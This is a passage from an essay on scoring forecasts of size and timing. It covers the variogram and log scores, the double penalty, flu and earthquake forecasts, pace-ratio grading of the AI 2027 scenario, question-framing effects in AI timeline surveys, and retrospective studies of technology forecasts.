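The scorer chooses the power p, often 0.5. In the example, the actual rise from month 6 to month 12 is always 2 doublings. The forecaster who sees no link expects a rise of 1, 2 or 3 doublings, averaging 2. If p is 2, the actual squared rise is 4 and this forecaster's average squared rise is 4.5, for a score of 0.25. The forecaster with the right link scores 0. If p is 1, both score 0. A capability record never falls, so with p = 1 the score compares only average rises and can't detect a missing link. With the usual 0.5, the penalty for missing the link is under 0.001, so that power would be a poor choice for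 capability records.

The variogram score also gives a perfect 0 to the forecaster who was a doubling too high throughout, because the forecast rises were right. It is proper but not strictly proper, and it makes sense only alongside a score for the sizes themselves.

A simpler way to test the links between dates is to collect a new forecast every few months, so that nobody has to describe a distribution over paths. This works because the log score of a whole path equals the sum of the log scores of successive forecasts, each made with knowledge of what has happened so far. In the example, both forecasters get 0.69 at month 6. At month 12, the first gets 0 and the second gets another 0.69.

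This would penalize A and B heavily. Both assumed that the pace never changes, so after a reading of 4.2 hours at month 6, they would have to forecast 9 hours at month 12 with certainty. That is correct in the invented example, but it would be a very poor forecast for a real record, which moves in jumps. None of their scores so far reflects this weakness.

### The double penalty

Suppose the record stays level for two months, jumps by two doublings in the third, and then stays level. One forecaster predicted the same jump one month later, another predicted no progress, and a third predicted half a doubling every month.

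| Forecast | Squared error on monthly gains | Squared error on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Jump one month late | 8 | 4 |
| No progress | 4 | 8 |
| Half a doubling a month | 3 | 1.5 |

Scoring monthly gains gives the worst score to the forecaster who predicted the jump, because it penalizes them once for missing the jump in month 3 and again for predicting one in month 4 that didn't happen. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. It is a familiar problem with storms, where a detailed forecast that puts the rain slightly in the wrong place can score worse than a forecast of no rain.

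Scoring the record itself removes the second penalty. Once the late jump has arrived, the forecast matches the record again, while the flat forecast stays two doublings short. This is a good reason to ask about the best result so far rather than each month's gain. The problem remains for quantities that can fall, such as monthly revenue or the score of the newest model.

The steady forecast scores better in both columns, which is reasonable if nobody could have known the month of the jump. But it doesn't help a user who needs to know that progress will come in one jump. A forecaster can report both the single jump and the uncertainty about its month by spreading the jump's probability over several months, which is another reason to ask for distributions.

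### Flu peaks and earthquakes

Epidemic forecasters have long had to predict both a size and a date. In the FluSight contest, teams gave probabilities for the week when the flu season would peak and for the height of the peak, measured as the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The organizers scored the two forecasts separately with a log score. Separate scoring shows whether a team is bad at timing or size, but it ignores how the two are related, so a hospital can't work out the probability of a high peak in the next month from the two forecasts.

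For several seasons the organizers also gave credit for near misses. They added up the probability a team had placed on the correct week and the weeks either side of it, and took the logarithm of the total. Johannes Bracher pointed out in 2019 that this made the score improper. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to week 4, 20% to week 5 and 40% to week 6. Reporting those probabilities honestly gets an expected penalty of 0.41. Reporting 100% for week 5, which the forecaster thinks unlikely, gets full credit in all three cases and a penalty of 0. Accepting AI milestone forecasts that are "right to within a month" would create the same problem. The CRPS gives partial credit for near misses and is proper.

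Earthquake researchers use something closer to a grid. In a California test that began in 2006, teams forecast the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more over five years, for each small area and each narrow band of magnitude. If the forecast for a cell is λ and n earthquakes occur, the penalty is

λ − n ln λ + ln n!,

which is the log score for a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant rate. With λ = 0.05, an earthquake costs 3.05 and a quiet period costs 0.05. Adding up the cells scores number, place and size together. The sum treats cells as independent, although one large earthquake sets off others nearby. Cells in an AI grid have the same defect to a greater degree, since a single fast year can fill most of them.

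The best-known earthquake prediction to give both a size and a date was for Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted another around 1988, with about a 95% chance that it would come by 1993. The next earthquake of that size came in September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0.

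This forecast would have scored very well on size alone. On the date, its censored log score at the 1993 deadline was −ln 0.05, or 3.0, where lower is better. Someone who had assumed a constant rate of one earthquake every 22 years, regardless of when the last one happened, would have scored about 0.4. The regular spacing of past earthquakes was a plausible reason for confidence, but it was based on only five intervals. Forecasters who extrapolate a smooth capability trend to a particular quarter sometimes rely on about as little data.

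### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

Some forecasts describe a single path with no probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) describes in detail how AI might progress to superhuman systems in 2027, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power along the way. Because the scenario has no forecast surface, the scores above don't apply to it as they do to A and B. Kokotajlo and colleagues grade it with a pace ratio, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario.

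A's median path can serve as a scenario. A expected 3 doublings a year and the record rose by 2.17, so the pace ratio is 0.72. Comparing dates gives the same ratio, because A expected the record to reach 8 hours after 8 months, it took 11, and 8/11 is about 0.72. For B's median path the ratio is 1.45. The two methods give different ratios when a scenario predicts accelerating progress. Suppose a scenario predicts one doubling in the first six months and three in the next six, and the record gains two over the year. Measured by size, progress was 2/4 = 0.5 of what the scenario predicted. Measured by dates, the scenario predicted two doublings in 8 months and they took 12, so the ratio is 0.67.

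AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method: write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then adjust the forecast to be faster or slower. The project, which Kokotajlo runs, values this as a forecasting method separate from its mathematical models. The grades it gave the predictions for 2025 varied widely.

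| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems), mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two reference curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

To summarize such a list, the project averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the averaging method. Taking every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on pace but which the project considers less informative about AI's capabilities. This reasoning is sensible, but the choice changes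 the headline figure by almost 20 percentage points, much as the choice of grid decided between A and B.

The ratio converts directly into a date. If the scenario starts at date s and reaches a milestone at date d, and the pace ratio is c, the new date is

s + (d − s)/c.

If s is 2025.25 and d is the start of 2027, a ratio of 0.65 gives late 2027 and a ratio of 0.84 gives about May 2027. For the scenario's superintelligence at the end of 2027, 0.65 gives mid-2029. The project then moved its range for the whole transition later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

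An online exchange in October 2025 showed why a ratio can be more useful than a delay in months. *Checking in on AI-2027 (2025)* found that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, and concluded that progress was late by "weeks, not months". Commenters replied that the scenario was only four or five months old, so a month's delay meant progress was about 20% to 25% slower. At that pace, events the scenario placed in January 2027 would arrive around June, five months late.

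The pace ratio also avoids the double penalty. If every event in a scenario happens in the right order but a third later than predicted, a scorer who checks each date will mark most of them wrong, while the pace ratio shows that the events happened as predicted but more slowly. The forecaster can also see from the ratio how to fix the forecast, which a Brier score doesn't show.

### Updates in 2026

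In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress from about 65% to between 70% and 90%. Using 75%, it put the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's human programmers, in mid-2027. Using 60% gave early 2028. Part of the rise came not from faster progress but from the project's decision to stop counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench one, and the computing predictions for late 2025.

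Revenue, meanwhile, was well ahead of the scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that the scenario had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The latest reading, from November, instead measures how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. The update converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which it puts five months ahead of the scenario. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On this one measure, the scenario took about 24 months to reach a level that reality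 reached in 19, a pace ratio of about 1.26.

A steady ratio of 75% would have put the same speed-up in December 2027, 13 months after it happened. The project's probability forecasts did no better. In August, even the most aggressive of them put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times in November below 4%.

### What the pace ratio leaves out

*AI 2027* describes a single path, which nobody should expect to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* argued that a scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time will usually run too fast, because a step can be delayed by much more than it can be sped up.

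An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten steps have to happen in order, and each takes one month with a probability of 60% and three months otherwise. The most likely duration of every step is one month, so the scenario takes ten months. The average is 18 months, and the chance that all ten steps go as fast as the scenario is 0.6%. Forecasters who had exactly the right probabilities for every step would typically see a pace ratio of about 0.56. If *AI 2027* was built this way, a grade of 65% would not be a sign that its creators had overestimated the pace of progress. A co-author replied that they had combined likely steps with an effort to keep the whole trajectory plausible, which would make the bias smaller than in this example, though it is hard to say by how much.

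The ratio also ignores confidence. B's median path was off by a factor of 1.45, but the ratio would be identical had B been nearly certain of it or openly guessing. The repair is to attach a distribution to the speed. If the scenario takes s(x) months to reach size x, and the forecaster gives a distribution for the pace ratio c, then

G(x, t) = P(c ≥ s(x)/t),

which is a complete forecast surface that proper scores can handle. A's forecast already has this form: a scenario of 3 doublings a year and a pace ratio with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of a third.

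Another difficulty is that the starting point can change. The scenario included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the companies' own software research, which the project calls uplift. A METR trial then found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, and the project lowered its estimate for that period. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about equal to its old one for the start of the year, so uplift seemed to have barely increased. Suppose the old estimates were a speed-up of 1.3 at the start of the year and 1.5 by the end, and the new ones are 1.1 and 1.3. The ratio is zero if measured from the old starting point and 1 if measured from the new one. AI Futures Project said in its discussion of the February grades that the grading was "arguably" too harsh for this reason.

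The two results for time horizons have a similar cause. The ratio of 0.66 comes from comparing METR's figures with a curve that the project published with an error, while 1.04 comes from comparing them with a central path from its April 2025 model. If the horizon were the only measure, the milestone the scenario placed at the start of 2027 would move to late 2027 under the first curve and to December 2026 under the second. The project could have prevented the argument by publishing one reference curve and a fixed starting value for every measure.

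The benchmark can also cause a low ratio. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain of 2.5 points was about a fifth of the predicted 13, but because of the benchmark's flawed tests, 85% may have been near the limit of what honest solutions could achieve. The ratio also depends on which scores count. *Checking in on AI-2027* counted a score of 80% for the same model, from a set-up that makes several attempts at each problem, which would make the gain 8 points instead of 2.5. One commenter doubted that such scores should count.

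The most serious objection is that a single speed doesn't apply to everything. A ratio of 65% stretches the whole scenario evenly, including the later part, where AI does the research and progress accelerates. But different mechanisms drive the early and late parts, so slow benchmark gains in 2025 may be weak evidence of how fast AI will automate research in 2027. The 2026 figures support this objection. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, valuations lagged in 2025, and AI's contribution to research went from one of the weakest grades to five months ahead within a year.

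That last change may be too strong. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but argues that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI's share of the acceleration is smaller, and so is the lead over the scenario. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show how quickly AI systems would then match experts in other fields, where they may need data that is slow to collect. A pace ratio measured on one part of the scenario therefore can't set the speed of the next part, so each stage needs its own forecast.

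## Does the direction of the question change the answer?

A and B always answer consistently because one formula produces all their answers. A's median size at 12 months is 16 hours and A's median date for 8 hours is 8 months, and both imply three doublings a year. If real forecasters also worked from a single forecast surface, it wouldn't matter whether they were asked for the size at a given date or the date for a given size. Researchers have compared the two kinds of question several times, and the answers differ a lot.

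### Years or probabilities

The biggest experiments come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. A random half of the respondents gave the probability that AI could reach each milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 for one question). The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

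Both versions cover the same row of the forecast surface, which has one threshold and many dates. The first uses a date ladder, and the second asks for percentiles of the date. Each person saw only one version, so a large gap between the two halves must come from how the question was asked.

The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The people who gave years put a 50% chance of this milestone 17 years away, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

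Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers before any curve fitting.

| Milestone | Median answers when asked for years | Median answers when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

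For all tasks, each set of answers looks sensible by itself. The probabilities are close to what a constant chance of 1.7% a year would give, and the years are roughly what twice that chance would give. So a survey that used only one version would have no sign that anything was wrong. (For all occupations the gap is smaller at the one point where the two sets can be compared, 40 years against 50 for a 10% chance.)

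The version of the question also changes the scores. For high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the median probability is 50% in one half of the respondents and 30% in the other. If it arrives in time, the Brier scores for these medians are 0.25 and 0.49, and if it doesn't, they are 0.25 and 0.09. The two halves have the same expertise on average, so comparing their scores would mostly show the effect of how the question was asked.

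This effect appears in more than one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports it in every prediction question and in pilot studies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, found that people asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter. In a model that also included respondents' demographics, only the version of the question significantly predicted timeline length.

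A 2022 forecasting tournament gives weaker evidence in the same direction. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. Linear interpolation puts the 50% point at about 2077. When asked for the date of an "advanced AI" that could pass four specified tests, they gave a median of 2060. But the two milestones differ, so the direction of the question may explain only part of the gap.

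It's unclear why asking for years brings the dates closer. My best guess is that people hedge toward moderate numbers, which are probabilities well short of certainty in one version and years within a lifetime in the other. It's also unclear which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The 2023 survey could help settle this because it used both versions for 39 narrower tasks, some of which should resolve soon. The scorer would have to include pending tasks to avoid favoring the earlier dates.

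### All tasks or all occupations

The same survey also varied how it described the size. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task, and others forecast when machines could do every occupation. The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations should have been no later than the date for tasks.

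| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may also have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be able to do the work.

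In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add a third estimate. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This somewhat favors the earlier date, although the estimate ignores any acceleration and covers only each respondent's own area.

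Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions into a single forecast with a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. This forecast reasonably summarizes the disagreement, but it would be odd to score it as anyone's belief because neither group gave a median near 2073.

Fitting a curve to a person's answers can also distort them. The curve that AI Impacts used can match only two of the three points exactly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that this distortion hardly changed the group results. It would matter for scoring individuals, though. If the milestone were still pending after 150 years, the censored log score would be 2.3 for the person's own answer and 8.5 for the fitted curve.

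Newer surveys give earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 had been about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. But this survey left out physical work, had different respondents and came two years after the AI Impacts survey, which gave 2047, so the 17-year difference can't be attributed to the wording.

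### Sizes and dates in LEAP

All of those questions asked about dates. In the eighth wave of LEAP, the monthly expert panel, people answered both a size question and a date question about METR's 80% time horizon. The wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the longest horizon when it began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers, from which the doubling times can be calculated.

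| Group | Longest horizon by end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85 to 93 months |

The experts' first answer, a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, is log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings in the 8.4 months left in the year, or about 7 months per doubling. Their second answer, 8 hours at some point in 2030, is another 1.23 doublings in 36 to 48 months, or roughly two and a half to three years per doubling. The first answer implies progress at least four times as fast as the second.

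The three groups nearly agreed about size. The pace implied by each group's first answer would lead to 8 hours between September and December 2027, but the dates they gave were up to nine years apart. A size question that looks only eight months ahead may therefore show very little about how people's longer-term forecasts differ.

These answers don't contradict each other outright, because progress could slow sharply after 2026. But uncertainty about the pace isn't enough to explain the gap, since A and B are both quite unsure of the pace and their median sizes and median dates still match.

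Some people may have doubted that METR could measure the milestone. An 80% horizon has usually been about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, so 8 hours at 80% would mean about 40 hours at 50%, far above the 16 hours at which METR's suite stops being reliable. METR also skips some releases. Someone with these doubts could reasonably give a later date than their view of AI progress would suggest.

Reading a group's medians as one person's forecast can also be misleading. Suppose three experts expect 3, 3.4 and 4 hours by the end of 2026, and 8 hours in 2028, 2033 and 2030 respectively. The medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, a pair of answers that no expert gave. The doubling time they imply, two and a half to three years, might not match any expert's forecast either.

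Still, the medians show that many experts weren't assuming a steady pace. At least half expected 3.4 hours or more by the end of 2026, which at a steady pace would mean reaching 8 hours by September 2027. To expect 8 hours in 2030 at a steady pace, a person would have to expect only about 2 hours at the end of 2026. Comparing each person's two answers would show how many expected a slowdown and how many hadn't noticed that their answers didn't match.

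On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median end-of-year forecast on the size question. Measured in doublings, the rise to that horizon was 89% of what the median expert had expected by December.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, it is now around 5.4 hours and would reach 8 hours early in 2027. The new tasks may not be comparable with those in LEAP's question, and the ratio between the two horizons could have changed. But the experts' date now looks a few years too late, and the size they forecast for the end of 2026 looks too low by about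 two-thirds of a doubling.

### Whether it happens, then when

A date question is awkward for someone who thinks the milestone may never happen. In the AI Impacts survey, some people typed "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years, and the researchers recorded this as 100 million years. As a result, the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

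Two-part elicitation avoids this problem by first asking for the probability that the event happens by some distant date, and then asking when it will happen if it does. LEAP's eighth wave did this for AGI. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year, assuming that this happens. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

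The median expert gave 80% for the first part. For the second, they gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80% for the first part, and their median year for the second was 2047.

To get the ordinary date forecast, the two parts have to be multiplied:

P(AGI by t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by t, if before 2100)

The chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. The chance reaches 50% when the second part is 62.5%, which is around 2057. A reader who sees "median 2050" in a headline could easily miss this. (The product of two group medians is also only an approximation to the median of each person's product.)

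The two parts should also be scored together. The combined forecast gave a 60% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2050, so if it hasn't arrived by then, the censored log score is 0.51. Using only the second part would give 0.69, as if the experts had been certain that AGI would come before 2100. Scoring the second part only after AGI arrives is worse, because it rewards claiming early dates.

### How long a window is

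People often give almost the same probability whether the window is short or long. AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and asked another for the probability that this would happen within the next 100 years. The median was 5% for both, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. This evidence is only suggestive, because someone could consistently think that the danger will come within a century or not at all.

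A more striking case comes from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050. In a survey soon afterward, a group that included them gave only 13% by 2070. For experts, the figures were 45.5% and 25%. But the later survey had far more respondents and probably a harder test for AGI. It required AI that can fully replace human labor cheaply or transform the world to a similar degree, while the tournament relied on Bostrom's opinion.

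Window length seems to matter more when people see several windows at once. In the AI Impacts table, the probabilities for all tasks rise from 10% to 30% to 50%, about as they should. But 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for the chance that an event has happened by a given date. Grace and colleagues discarded those answers.

Ignoring the window can make a forecaster's score much worse. If someone believes that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it is still pending, the right probabilities for it arriving within 1, 5 and 10 years are 10%, 41% and 65%. Answering 40% each time raises their expected total Brier score from 0.56 to 0.71. Most of the increase comes from the shortest and longest windows, so a survey that asked only about five years would not reveal the mistake.

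### A probability or a share of the panel

LEAP's researchers misinterpreted the answers to one of their first questions. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked people what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23% of panelists, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

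The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, separates three questions that the report had treated as one: the probability that progress is rapid, the probability that most panelists choose "rapid", and the share of panelists who choose it. The answers can be far apart. For example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't.

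The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, which is the best answer under squared error, the rule LEAP uses to score the question. Under absolute error, the best answer is the median share, 20%. Neither answer equals the 23% probability. Readers also can't work backward from a share to a probability, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who thinks there's a 23% chance that everyone will.

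The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". The correction doesn't show which question the respondents thought they were answering. At least one, a superforecaster, said afterward that he had misread the question. The scenario descriptions ran three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end.

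The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a count of the panel's votes can settle a forecast. The institute also pointed out that other evidence supports the report's main findings, and titotal accepts this. The best solution is titotal's proposal to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and then add a question about the panel that can be scored. The AGI question in the eighth wave is an improvement because forecasters give the probability of a majority vote, which has a yes-or-no outcome, though they are still predicting what panelists will say.

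### Asking in both directions

A survey that asks only one kind of question can't reveal most of these problems. Asking both kinds takes a few extra minutes per person, and the procedure can be simple.

1. Ask for the size at two dates and the date for two sizes, on one named version of the measure. For the dates, ask first whether the milestone will happen at all. Randomize which kind of question comes first.
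2. Turn the answers into one chart, with dates along the bottom and sizes up the side, and mark the median and the range for each answer.
3. State in plain words what the answers imply together, including the doubling time between each pair of points.
4. Let the forecaster change any answer, or keep them all and give a reason.
5. Save both the original and the revised answers, and score both.

A person who gave the median expert's answers would see that they expect a doubling every 7 months until December and then one every two and a half to three years. Their first answer, at a steady pace, leads to 8 hours in September 2027, and their second leads back to about 2 hours at the end of 2026. They might change the date or the size, or explain that they expect computing power to run short in 2027. Any of these is more useful than the two original answers because it gives a scorer a single surface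 to test.

The chart could also do harm, because a straight line on it may look like the correct answer, and people with good reasons to expect a slowdown or a jump might change their forecasts to fit it. The original answers are therefore worth keeping for comparison. If the revised forecasts score worse, the surveyors should stop showing the chart and average the answers from the two directions, as AI Impacts does.

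## Are dates harder to forecast than sizes? The record of technology forecasts

Most forecasts of AI milestones are too recent to show whether people are worse at dates or at sizes. Forecasts of technology in general go back much further, and researchers have graded several thousand of them. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to include predicting an invention, its timing and its performance. Graders have mostly checked whether the invention happened. Fewer have checked when, and fewer still have checked how well it performed.

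### Whether it happened

Two well-known evaluations found that fewer than half of old technology predictions came true. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions by Americans with what followed and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way. General technical expertise improved accuracy little at best, and expertise in the specific field didn't improve it.

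The other evaluation covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists graded the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication.

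All 100 innovations had the same deadline, so a scorer could have treated them as yes-or-no questions if Kahn and Wiener had given probabilities. If "very likely" meant 90% and 45 of the innovations arrived on time, the average Brier score would be 0.45, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. If "very likely" meant 60%, the same 45 arrivals would give a score of 0.27, only slightly worse than 0.25.

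Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more favorable result in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They had experts assess the accuracy of each statement in forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and the average was 0.76. This average isn't the share of forecasts that came true, so it doesn't show that these forecasters were better than Kahn and Wiener.

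The largest record comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. For each topic, such as a vaccine or a type of computer network, they give the year they expect it to be realized. Expert panels later judged the 4,320 topics from the first five surveys and found that about 70% had been fully or partly realized (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

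That figure depends heavily on counting forecasts that were only partly realized. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

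The share of the experts' forecasts that were fully realized fell steadily, from 28% to 10%. The share that were at least partly realized was slightly higher in the last survey (68%) than in the first (64%).

The share of topics that experts judged unrealized didn't shrink with time. Yokoo suggests that those topics were either impossible within a few decades or had become pointless. For example, the 1992 panel expected a worldwide ISDN telephone network by 2004, but other technology made it unnecessary. About 30% of the unrealized topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys failed at least partly for this reason. So a date forecast for a technology should leave a substantial probability on "never", even when the technology is physically possible.

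### When it happened

Yokoo's panels didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say in which year a technology was realized. Two of Yokoo's examples show that predicted dates can be much too late or much too early. In 1997 the experts predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015, and the announcement of Dolly the sheep followed almost immediately. The expected date for a treatment that prevents cancer from spreading has moved later in every survey.

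Yokoo blames the cloning miss partly on the use of the median, which hides the forecasts of the few experts who expect a breakthrough. The second round may make this worse by drawing experts toward the majority view. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) reexamined earlier surveys with that bias in mind. Repeated topics are useful for such work, and in transport alone, researchers at HSE University analyzed 647 observations across 167 topics, or almost four per topic.

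The Japanese record could support a proper date score. The panels have reassessed the old topics every five years, so many topics must have been realized between two known assessments. The log score could use the probability that a forecast gave to that interval, as it could for a benchmark that someone runs only occasionally. The surveys also report the years by which a quarter, half and three quarters of the experts expected each topic to be realized. These quartiles describe disagreement between experts, but one expert's uncertainty could be much wider.

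In a 1987 Delphi study, fifty licensed professionals in cognitive rehabilitation estimated separately how likely each of 31 developments was and when it would probably happen. Finley and Parente (2019) checked these forecasts in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*. LEAP's two-part question about AGI has the same form.

Experts may be better at forecasting whether something will happen than when. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues graded about 300 forecasts. They found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to have happened, but quantitative methods were the best at timing, and forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. A larger 2012 study by the same group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. According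 to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), it also found that numerical trends did better than opinion and short-term forecasts did better than longer ones.

### The 30% rule

Experts look worse in the most detailed evaluation of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and was able to check 435 of the forecasts. They covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology.

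The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 35% of forecasts succeeded. Dropping 12 forecasts with extreme errors leaves 423, which can be split by method.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened at some point | Happened close enough to the date | Average date error, if it happened |
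|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and gaming | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10.1 years |

Here expert forecasting was the least accurate method for predicting both whether something would happen and when. Fye and colleagues found the opposite about whether. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one RAND study published in 1964, and all of the qualitative trends came from one NASA document. The comparison of methods is therefore partly a comparison of individual reports, and the RAND study alone is weak evidence about experts in general.

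A quantity that keeps growing will also pass almost any level eventually. If a growing city is forecast to reach five million people, the only real question is when, whereas a new vaccine may never arrive. So trend forecasts do better on whether something will happen partly because the events they predict are more likely to happen.

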